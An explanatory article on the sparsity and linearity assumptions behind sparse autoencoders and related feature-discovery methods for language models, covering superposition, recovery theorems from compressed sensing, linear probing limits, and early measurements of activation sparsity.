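# Sparsity and Linearity: The Assumptions Behind Feature-Discovery Methods and How They Have Been Tested

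## What do feature-discovery methods assume about a network's activations?

Feature-discovery methods are techniques for finding which properties of its input a neural network represents internally. They are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain trained networks by analyzing their internal computations. A popular method for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first one's internal state as a short list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone.

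Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and related methods depend on two assumptions. The linearity assumption is that each property has its own fixed direction in the network's internal state, and that the state is a weighted sum of these directions. The sparsity assumption is that only a small fraction of these properties is present in any one input. Both began as plausible guesses, and they need testing because a method that assumes them will return a sparse sum of directions whether or not the network works that way.

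### Neurons and superposition

A network computes in layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input. In a language model, each position holds one token, which is a word or a piece of one. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model used in many of the experiments, each activation has 2,304 numbers, so it is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in Arabic or being about a certain person.

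Networks would be easiest to study if each neuron, a single number in a layer's activation, represented one feature. Some vision networks come close to this, with neurons that respond to curves, but language models mostly don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

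One explanation is superposition, in which the layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They generated artificial features, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A linear map compressed the features into fewer dimensions, and the network then had to reconstruct them using the map's transpose, a bias (an added constant) and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

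With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were zero more often. When they were never zero, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon shows how features in superposition interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, a reading along either neighbour gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and a reading along either of the two far directions gives cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' false readings while lowering the true one to 0.69. This works when only one feature is active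 at a time. But if the first and third features are both active with strength 1, their sum points exactly along the second direction with length 0.62. The second feature alone, active at 0.62, would produce the same activation, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases. Superposition is therefore useful only when such coincidences are rare, which means features must be sparse. It also needs the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, because it cannot filter out the false readings.

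Elhage and colleagues made their data sparse because they believed real features are sparse. Their toy networks show what training does with sparse features, but not whether the features in language are sparse. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which four features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and a single on/off neuron has to represent them all. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it fires for two, so the network predicts better by mixing features.

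### The additive model

If superposition does occur, single neurons are the wrong place to look, and the search turns to directions. The model behind the search is

x = b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ + ε

where x is the activation, fᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly the feature is present, b is a constant vector and ε is a small error. In superposition m is larger than d. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, split this model into its two hypotheses, and the split is worth keeping, since either half can fail alone.

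Linearity concerns the fᵢ. Each feature contributes along the same direction every time, in proportion to its strength, whatever other features are present. The feature itself may be a complicated function of the text; only the step from features to activation has to be linear. (The strong form of the assumption covers every feature, the weak form only some. An SAE needs something close to the strong form, because it tries to rebuild the whole activation out of directions.)

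Sparsity means that nearly all the aᵢ are zero on any one input, so few features are active. "Few" can be relative to the total number of features or to the number of dimensions, d. Eighty active features are about 0.1% of a total of 73,728, but 80 is 3.5% of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Deng and colleagues require the number of active features to be far below d. Theorems about when a search can recover the true directions also put limits on that number.

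A network could satisfy one assumption and not the other. Its features would be linear but dense if hundreds of them were present on every token at varying strengths, each with its own direction. Alternatively, the features might be sparse, with only a handful active at once, but include one, such as the day of the week, whose values lie on a circle and so can't be represented by a single direction.

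Linearity had a fair amount of support from the start. In older word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words), "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", which suggests that gender has a direction. Elhage and colleagues also argue that linear features suit the way networks compute, since most of the computation consists of linear functions and a neuron in the next layer can read off a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a direction.

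The case for sparsity was based on the fact that most concepts are absent from most text. Most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, to use Elhage and colleagues' example, and Arabic script made up 0.13% of tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data. This argument is good for topics, names and scripts, but weaker for properties that every token has, such as its position in the text or its part of speech, which a language model presumably tracks too.

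### From image patches to language models

The idea of describing data as a sum of a few learned ingredients is older than language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to small patches of natural photographs in 1996. The ingredients that came out looked like short edges at various angles, much like the patterns to which cells in the visual cortex respond. The general technique is sparse coding: find a dictionary, meaning a set of directions, and for each data point a few weights on it that together rebuild the point. In the notation of Deng and colleagues, with n activations as the columns of a matrix X, the dictionary as Φ and the weights as α, one minimises

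(1/n) · ( ‖X − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ )

The first term is the squared error. The second is the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by a number λ that sets how heavily it counts. The usual procedure alternates between searching for the best weights with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the weights fixed.

Manaal Faruqui and colleagues applied the technique to word vectors in 2015. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used it to separate the senses of ambiguous words, reasoning that the vector for a word like "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its different meanings. Yun and colleagues applied it in 2021 to all the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* then gave a reason to expect sparse sums inside networks generally, and Lee Sharkey and colleagues tried using an SAE to find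 them in an early report. The first substantial SAE results on language models came in autumn 2023, when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, and work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic appeared within weeks of each other.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They found that a large share of the papers assume linearity to justify a method without testing it.

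### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation x and passes it through three steps. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number for each latent, a latent being one hidden unit of the SAE. An activation function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder multiplies what remains by a second matrix and adds another bias:

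x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The output x̂ therefore has the same form as the additive model, with latents in place of features, but this does not show that a given latent matches a feature.

Training runs the SAE on a large collection of activations while the language model stays unchanged, and adjusts the two matrices and the biases to reduce the loss

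‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

where S(z) is a penalty that grows as z becomes less sparse. The natural penalty is the count of non-zero latents, but a count changes in jumps and offers no slope for training to follow. The first language model SAEs therefore used the L1 norm.

The L1 penalty makes active latents too small. Suppose a latent's direction is exactly right and its true strength is a. Training then minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's value, and the minimum is at z = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, z is 0.9. Every active latent is reduced by the same amount, and one whose true strength is below λ/2 is set to zero. Training can also lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder columns. The usual remedy is to hold the columns at length 1.

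Much of the later work on SAEs consists of better ways to choose which latents stay on. Four versions recur in the experiments:

- ReLU: negative numbers become zero, and the L1 penalty pushes the rest towards zero.
- TopK: the k largest latents stay on for every input, with no penalty, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed.
- BatchTopK: in a batch of n inputs the n × k largest latents stay on, so k is only an average; the method comes from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*.
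- JumpReLU: each latent has its own learned threshold and is zero below it, with a penalty on the count of active latents; Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, worked out how to estimate a slope for the thresholds.

The choice of activation function in a sparse autoencoder determines which version of the sparsity assumption it makes. TopK assumes that every token has the same number of active features. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token, and Bussmann and colleagues found that the count ranged from a single latent on some tokens to more than 80 on others. ReLU and JumpReLU fix neither number and instead add a sparsity penalty to the training loss.

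Bricken and colleagues tried several classical sparse coding methods before settling on the SAE, and gave two reasons for their choice. First, an SAE scales to very large datasets (they trained on 8 billion activations). Second, its encoder is about as simple as a layer of the network, whereas a more powerful method might find directions that the network itself can't recover. Exact sparse coding is so hard computationally that a network is very unlikely to be solving it between one layer and the next.

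*Towards Monosemanticity* trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 81% of the tokens that activate it and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in a similar way. Dictionaries have since grown. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and a typical research sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, such as those in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), has 73,728 latents, with 80 to 320 active per token.

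### What other methods assume

SAEs have older competitors, which make do with less. In the table, d is the number of dimensions of the activation.

| Method | What it fits | Linearity | Sparsity | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A direction that separates labelled examples of one chosen property | Assumed for that property only | Not assumed | One per property |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions at right angles that capture the most variance | Assumed | Not assumed | At most d |
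| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Directions whose weights vary independently and do not follow a bell curve | Assumed | Not required, though sparse weights qualify | Usually at most d |
| Classical sparse coding | A dictionary, with a separate search for the weights of each activation | Assumed | Assumed | Can exceed d |
| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary, with one trained encoder that computes all weights in a single pass | Assumed | Assumed, and simple enough for the encoder to detect | Can exceed d |

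A probe needs someone to name the property beforehand, so it can confirm a feature but not discover one. PCA needs no labels, but it can't describe superposition because its directions are at right angles. Cunningham and colleagues compared the directions from an SAE with those from PCA and ICA, with single neurons and with random directions in Pythia-70M, a small model. The SAE's directions were the easiest to interpret in the early layers. By layer 4, ICA had caught up, and in the final layer the SAE's advantage was minimal.

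### How researchers score the results

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can check a dictionary against one. Researchers rely on stand-ins. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a standard set of tests for SAEs, give 20 to 200 as the usual range. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

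1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. People usually read L0 and explained variance together, as a trade-off, but even the best possible trade-off can be worthless. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation its own direction and reach perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1, and we would learn nothing from it.

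A related score, loss recovered, measures how much of the language model's predictive ability remains when x̂ replaces x. It is 0 if the activation is replaced by zeros and 1 if the original is kept. Replacing an activation with zeros harms the model so much that even a poor reconstruction can score high. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

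Automated interpretability tests whether a latent has a meaning that can be put into words. A language model reads passages where the latent is active and writes a description. It then uses only that description to predict where the latent will be active in new passages. The score is the accuracy of those predictions or, in the earlier version that Cunningham and colleagues used, their correlation with the latent's actual activation values.

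Sparse probing starts with a concept that people have already labelled, such as the sentiment of a review. It picks the k latents (often just one) whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples and trains a simple classifier on them. High accuracy means that a few latents capture the concept.

Small differences on these last two scores deserve little weight. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Given how much the scores varied, two SAEs tested once each must differ by 0.016 in automated interpretability, or by 0.035 in single-latent probing accuracy, before the gap can be distinguished from noise. A newer probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 lowers the second threshold to 0.004.

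## Why is sparsity needed to recover features, and how much of it is enough?

When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, an activation alone does not determine which features produced it. Leave out the constant and the error term of the additive model and write it as

x = Fa

where the columns of F are the m feature directions and a is the list of their strengths. Such a list is a code for x. The activation supplies d equations for m unknowns, and when m is larger than d, one solution always brings infinitely many others with it. A method needs an extra rule to choose among them. Sparse coding uses the rule that the code with the fewest non-zero strengths is the right one.

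### Three directions in a plane

The smallest case has three features in two dimensions. Suppose their directions are the unit vectors f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (1, 1)/√2, and the activation is (1, 1). The activation could consist of the first two features, each with strength 1, or of the third alone with strength √2 ≈ 1.41. It could also be a mixture of all three, with strength t for the third feature and 1 − t/√2 for each of the other two, for any t between 0 and √2.

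The solution depends on the rule used to choose it. The traditional rule for a system with too many unknowns is to minimise the sum of the squared strengths. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) explains that this always gives a single solution, which a simple formula computes. Here the strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, so all three features are active. Minimising the number of non-zero strengths instead gives the third feature alone, because every other solution has at least two non-zero strengths. Minimising the L1 norm gives the same result. The sum of the strengths is 2 − 0.41t, where t is the strength of the third feature, and it falls steadily from 2 for the first two features to 1.41 for the third alone.

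That result is wrong if the network had activated the first two features. A better algorithm would not help, since both cases produce the same activation. But when features are active rarely and independently, the sparser answer is usually right. Suppose each feature is active independently on 1% of inputs, always with the strengths above. The third then occurs on one input in 100 and the first two occur together on one in 10,000, so the sparser answer is right about 99% of the time. If the first two instead always occur together, on 1% of inputs, the sparser answer is right only half the time.

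### When the sparsest code is unique

Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, has several tests for whether a set of directions allows such confusions. The sharpest uses the spark, the smallest number of directions in the set that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that aren't all zero. In the example, no two directions are parallel, but f₁ + f₂ − √2f₃ = 0, so the spark is 3.

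Bruckstein and colleagues prove that a code with fewer than spark/2 non-zero entries is always the sparsest one for its activation. Suppose two different codes give the same activation. Their difference gives zero, so it has at least as many non-zero entries as the spark. It also can't have more non-zero entries than the two codes combined, so the two codes can't both have fewer than spark/2. In the example, spark/2 is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only codes with one active feature, not the pair f₁ and f₂.

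Codes with two active features can't be recovered reliably in this plane. The activation (1, 0.5) equals both f₁ + 0.5f₂ and 0.5f₁ + 0.71f₃. Both codes use two features, so counting active features can't distinguish them. Minimising the L1 norm always selects the second code (1.21 against 1.5), even when the first is the true one.

High-dimensional spaces can allow many more active features. Random directions in d dimensions almost surely have a spark of d + 1, the highest possible. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, that would make every code with up to 1,152 active features unique. But finding the spark of a given dictionary means searching through its subsets, which is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code.

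Mutual coherence is a cheaper substitute. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two different directions in the set, usually written μ, and it guarantees uniqueness for codes with fewer than

½ (1 + 1/μ)

active features. In the example μ is cos 45° ≈ 0.71 and the limit is 1.21, so again only one-feature codes qualify.

Coherence is easy to compute but pessimistic, because it depends only on the most similar pair of directions. When there are many more directions than dimensions, coherence can't fall much below 1/√d, so it can guarantee recovery of at most about √d/2 active features, which is 24 for Gemma-2-2B. A set of 73,728 random directions would have a coherence of about 0.13, which guarantees recovery of only 4 active features, and a single pair of related features with a cosine of 0.5 would lower that to 1. A typical research SAE for this model has 80 to 320 active latents,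 far more than this guarantee covers.

For larger numbers the standard tool is the restricted isometry property, which concerns how well the directions preserve the length of sparse codes. A dictionary has the property at order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Fa‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

for every code a with at most s non-zero entries. To recover codes with k active features, one needs the property at order 2k with δ below 1. The reason, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain, is that the difference between two such codes can have 2k non-zero entries, and F must not map it to zero. In the example δ is 0.71 at order 2, so one-feature codes stay distinct. At order 3 the code (1, 1, −√2) has length 2 and yet produces the zero vector, so no δ below 1 will do.

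Random directions have the restricted isometry property with high probability once the number of dimensions, d, reaches a constant times k log(m/k), where k is the number of active features and m is the number stored. This is the usual answer to how much sparsity is enough. The required number of dimensions grows roughly in proportion to k, but only logarithmically with m.

All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they allow negative strengths, which the additive model rules out. Two exactly opposite directions have a spark of 2, so the spark theorem gives no guarantee for them. But if strengths can't be negative and only one of the two features is active, we can tell which one from the activation. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored features in opposite pairs like this.

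### Finding the code

Even a unique code can be infeasible to find. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 active features from a million, and finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

Two shortcuts work when the code is sparse enough. One minimises the L1 norm among all codes that rebuild the activation exactly, which standard software can do. The other, orthogonal matching pursuit, is a greedy method that picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution and repeats the search on what is left, refitting the strengths of all the chosen directions each time. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that both find the sparsest code exactly whenever it has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active features. On the activation (1, 1), the greedy method compares readings of 1, 1 and 1.41 along the three directions, picks the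 third and stops because nothing is left over. Minimising the L1 norm gives the same code, and both methods are wrong if the first two features were the active ones.

### Recovering the dictionary

So far we have assumed that F is known. Researchers studying a language model have only its activations, so they must recover both the directions and the codes.

Without sparsity, the features cannot be recovered from the activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that for any invertible m × m matrix M, the dictionary FM with codes M⁻¹a produces exactly the same activations as F with codes a. Requiring sparse codes rules out nearly all of these alternatives, because M⁻¹a is usually dense even when a is sparse. One can still reorder the features, or double a direction's length and halve its strengths, but these ambiguities are harmless.

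Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that two conditions remove every other ambiguity. Two different codes with k or fewer active features must never produce the same activation, and the data must contain enough examples of every possible combination of k features. If the feature strengths are drawn at random, k + 1 examples of each combination are enough. Any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every example exactly, using at most k directions for each, must then consist of the true directions.

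The proof depends on features appearing in different combinations. Examples that share the same k active features span a k-dimensional subspace, and any alternative dictionary must span that subspace with k of its own directions. Subspaces that share a feature overlap. If k is 2, the plane spanned by features 1 and 2 meets the plane spanned by features 1 and 3 in a single line, which is the direction of feature 1.

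In the three-direction example, if only one feature is active at a time, all activations lie on three lines, and one example from each line is enough to determine the dictionary. If two are active at a time, the activations fill the whole quadrant between f₁ and f₂. Those two directions can reconstruct every activation, so the data contain no sign that f₃ exists.

The theorem assumes far more data than anyone could collect. With 73,728 features and 80 active at a time, there are about 10²⁷⁰ combinations, and each has to occur 81 times. Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion activations. Hillar and Sommer don't claim that this many examples are necessary, and the computer experiments they cite suggest that learning succeeds with fewer, at least when the number of features isn't much larger than the number of dimensions.

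Their theorem also compares only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, and nobody knows the true value of either for a language model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) relax this restriction in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that there are M true features with at most K active at once, that the dictionary maps different sparse codes to clearly different activations, and that every combination of K features occurs with richly varied strengths. Then no other dictionary with that mapping property can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active directions per input. If such a dictionary has fewer than M directions, it needs at least 2K active directions on some inputs.

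They illustrate the second result with an everyday analogy. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every morning might save a word by coining "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of one. However, the theorem does not exclude dictionaries larger than the true one, as long as they use at least K directions.

A second theorem by Peng and colleagues covers the more realistic case of a dictionary that is too small and only approximates the activations. With near-optimal training at the right sparsity, a dictionary of m directions still recovers the most common features. The guarantee covers each feature whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−α) with α above 1, the guarantee covers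 at least on the order of m^(1−1/α) features. With α = 2 and 65,536 directions, that is only on the order of 256, though the simulations in the same paper recovered a much larger fraction.

Some patterns in the data defeat any method of this kind. If two features always occur together, their directions can't be separated. A milder problem arises when one feature implies another. Suppose "jazz" is active only when "music" is, with directions g and f and strengths c and a. Then for any positive λ

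af + cg = (a + λc)f + c(g − λf)

Both sides use two directions, and each direction is active on the same inputs as before, so neither sparsity nor reconstruction can determine the direction of "jazz". A method could still learn exactly when the feature is active, and a third theorem by Peng and colleagues shows that a large enough dictionary does so for both the general and the specific feature. But someone trying to change the model's behaviour by adding the "jazz" direction to its activations would not know which version to add.

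### Represented along a line, but not readable by a probe

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation is the linearity assumption itself. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, can recover each feature's strength. Elhage and colleagues had supposed that a linear probe could read any feature that has its own direction.

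In the three-direction example, the code is unique, but a linear probe can't detect every feature. If only one feature is active at a time, one can read off the code by checking which of the three lines the activation lies on. But no linear probe can detect the third feature. The point (0.5, 0.5) lies on that feature's line, halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), two points where the feature is absent. A linear probe's reading at the midpoint is the average of its readings at those two points, so it can't be higher than both, and no threshold separates the midpoint from them.

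This happens because there are more features than dimensions, not because of the angles between them. With only f₁ and f₃, the probe (1, −1) gives exactly 1 on f₁ and 0 on f₃, even though the two directions are 45 degrees apart. The probe fails once f₂ is added, because it gives −1 on f₂. The two-feature case also shows that the best probe for a feature need not point in the feature's own direction, which is one reason an SAE's encoder and decoder can differ.

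In higher dimensions, every other active feature shifts a probe's reading in proportion to the overlap between the probe and that feature's direction. This interference is worst when all k shifts have the same sign. Each overlap must then stay below τ/k to keep the total error below a tolerance τ. Random directions achieve this for m features in about k² log(m)/τ² dimensions, so a layer can hold exponentially many linearly readable features as long as few are active at once.

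Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement does much better. They put the overlaps between all m probes and all m directions into a square matrix, which has diagonal entries close to 1 and rank at most d. If d is too small, the other entries can't all be tiny, so any sizeable group of features contains a pair that interfere. There are then so many interfering pairs that at least one probe picks up interference from 2k other features. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and the probe gives a false reading when those features are all active together.

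The two ways of reading features therefore need different numbers of dimensions:

- Nonlinear recovery, such as L1 minimisation: d ≈ k log(m/k)
- Linear recovery: d ≈ (k²/log k) log(m/k)

The number of dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery grows in proportion to the number of active features, while the number needed for linear recovery grows almost with its square. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million features with 100 active, where nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A common activation size, 4,096 dimensions, is well above the first figure and far below the second. The table adds two cases, using natural logarithms and ignoring the constants in both formulas.

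| Features stored (m) | Active at once (k) | Dimensions for nonlinear recovery | Dimensions for linear recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 920 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 220 | 1,400 |
| 73,728 | 80 | 550 | 10,000 |

If we solve the formulas for the number of active features instead, Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions could represent a million features with about 280 active at once under nonlinear recovery, or about 26 under linear recovery.

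These numbers show how the requirements scale, but they are not exact minimums, because the unknown constants could shift them considerably. The proof of the linear bound also requires a tolerance above k^1.5 · √5/√m. For a million features with 100 active, that threshold is 2.2, which is more than the maximum strength of 1.

The linear bound also covers the worst possible combination of active features. Typical combinations cause less interference because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. If features are random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 of them are active at strength 1, a probe's output for an absent feature is typically within about 0.16 of zero. Even then, a million probes with a threshold of 0.5 would give about 690 false alarms on each input, compared with only 100 features that are actually active.

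For features that are either on or off, Garg and colleagues prove that the linear bound still holds when the probe has the form σ(weighted sum + bias), where σ is any increasing function of a single number. The encoder of a ReLU SAE computes each latent this way, with ReLU as σ. The proof does not cover TopK, where whether a latent stays on also depends on the other latents.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive linear representations without assuming sparsity. They assume that a model predicts the next token perfectly and that the text almost completely reveals the concepts behind it. Under these and some further conditions, the model's final activation is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the possible combinations of concepts. They conclude that a linear probe trained on labelled examples sets an upper limit on how well an SAE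 can recover a concept. Judging an SAE by that limit is unreliable under superposition, because a sparse search can find features that no linear probe can read.

### What the theorems take for granted

The condition least likely to hold for language is that every combination of features occurs. A token in Arabic script is not also in Korean script, and many chemistry features occur together in a passage about chemistry. Other recovery results instead make simpler statistical assumptions that are no more realistic. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, assumes that all features are active independently and with the same probability. In the three-direction example, the sparse answer was likely to be correct because the first two features were independent.

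The theorems also assume that no input has more than k active features. Dense features, such as a token's position or part of speech, could push an input past that limit even if all the others were sparse. Hillar and Sommer's proof also assumes that activations are exact sums of features, which is probably a less serious idealisation. They report experiments in which learning still succeeds with small inaccuracies in the data, and Peng and colleagues' second theorem allows approximate reconstruction.

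Finally, training may fail to find the right dictionary even when it is unique. Hillar and Sommer's result applies to a dictionary that already reconstructs the data exactly with k active directions, and they leave open when a learning algorithm will reach one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one SAE training algorithm recovers all the features, but only for data that follow a particular statistical model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that standard SAEs learned substantially wrong directions on artificial data, even though a search that used the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly.

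## How has the sparsity of language model activations been measured, and what was found?

The recovery theorems require that few features be active on each input, and only measurement can show whether language models meet that condition. Early work on sparse coding in language models checked whether people could describe the resulting directions, which tests interpretability, not sparsity. In 2023, Deng and colleagues made the first direct attempt to measure sparsity by applying classical sparse coding to the activations of small language models and finding how few directions it needed to reconstruct them.

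### Four measures of sparsity

Their procedure finds the weights greedily, much like orthogonal matching pursuit but without refitting the earlier weights. Each chosen direction gets a weight equal to its dot product with what is left of the activation, minus λ/2. The search stops when the next weight would be zero or negative.

To turn the resulting weights into a number, Deng and colleagues wanted a measure that comes out near k when k features are fully active. It should also stay the same when all activations grow by the same factor, and change only slightly when the activations do. They compared four candidates, where n is the number of activations, X the activations, Φ the dictionary, α the weights and ‖α‖∞ the largest weight in a code:

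- Non-zero count: ‖α‖₀ / n, the average number of non-zero weights.
- Final loss: ℒ = (‖X − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁) / n, the quantity that sparse coding minimises.
- Average coefficient norm: ‖α‖₁ / ‖α‖∞, with both norms averaged over the activations. (The general version raises the weights to a power p, but they mostly used p = 1.)
- Normalised loss: ℒ / (λ‖α‖∞), again with the average largest weight.

Suppose the code for one activation has a weight of 1, two weights of 0.5 and twenty weights of 0.01. Three directions account for 2 of the total weight of 2.2, but the count of nonzero weights is 23. The largest weight is 1, so the coefficient norm is 2.2. If the squared error is 0.02 and λ is 0.1, the final loss is 0.02 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.24, and the normalised loss is 0.24/0.1 = 2.4.

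| Measure | Value for this code | Value if activations and λ are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero count | 23 | 23 |
| Final loss | 0.24 | 24 |
| Average coefficient norm | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Normalised loss | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The count is fragile because tiny weights add as much to it as large ones. With λ at 0.1, a direction with a dot product of 0.051 adds one to the count, while one with 0.049 adds nothing. The normalised loss equals the coefficient norm when the reconstruction is perfect. Otherwise it adds a penalty for whatever the code left out, which is 0.2 here, so a code can't look sparse just by ignoring part of the activation.

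The last column of the table depends on λ growing with the activations. Deng and colleagues found that a λ of about 10% of the largest weight worked best, and they adjusted it to that level when they had enough compute.

### Calibration on artificial data

They first tried the measures on synthetic data for which they knew the average number of active features. They chose 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions as the features and made each one active with probability a/1,024, so that a features were active on average. Each data point was the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by a random strength between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. They then ran sparse coding on 16,384 of these data points with a dictionary of 2,048 directions.

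Since the average strength of an active feature was one half, Deng and colleagues took half the number of active features, a/2, as the right answer. The coefficient norm and the normalised loss tracked a/2 up to about 20 and then levelled off. A reading of 20 on these data therefore means about 40 active features at half strength, or 20 at full strength. The non-zero count was too high. The final loss can't be compared with a number of features because it depends on the scale of the data.

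A useful measure must also give a different reading on data that are not sparse sums. They used three controls:

- Gaussian data, in which every coordinate independently follows a bell curve.
- Heavy-tailed data, in which the directions are random and the lengths follow a Cauchy distribution, so that a few vectors are enormously longer than the rest.
- Rademacher data, in which every coordinate is 1 or −1 at random.

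The coefficient norm and the normalised loss clearly separated the sparse sums from all three. The non-zero count failed on the heavy-tailed data, and the final loss failed on the Gaussian data. The count probably failed because λ rises with the largest weights. A few huge vectors raise λ, so the procedure stops after giving most of the other, much shorter vectors only a few non-zero weights. The coefficient norm avoids this problem because the huge vectors dominate both of its averages, and representing those vectors takes many directions.

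These results held when Deng and colleagues halved or doubled the noise. With a dictionary four times larger than the true number of features, the measures tracked the true number of features in each sum up to about 16, and with 2,048 true features, up to about 32. In 64 dimensions they no longer separated sums of 20 features well from the controls, since 20 is almost a third of 64. Deng and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when features far outnumber dimensions, because the sums then start to look Gaussian. Their largest test had eight features per dimension, while a Gemma-2-2B SAE with 73,728 latents has 32 for each of the model's 2,304 dimensions.

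### Results on small language models

The first real data that Deng and colleagues tested were token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before any layer processes the text. The embeddings came from four small versions of BERT (a Google model that fills in missing words), three TinyStories models (trained on simple children's stories), and models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. For every model, the normalised loss was far below its value for Gaussian data and within the range where the calibration had worked. The decomposition explained over 90% of the variance.

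The number of active features grew with the number of embedding dimensions, but more slowly. The directions were often interpretable. For example, the three strongest for the GPT-2 token "season" correspond to television and radio shows, the seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

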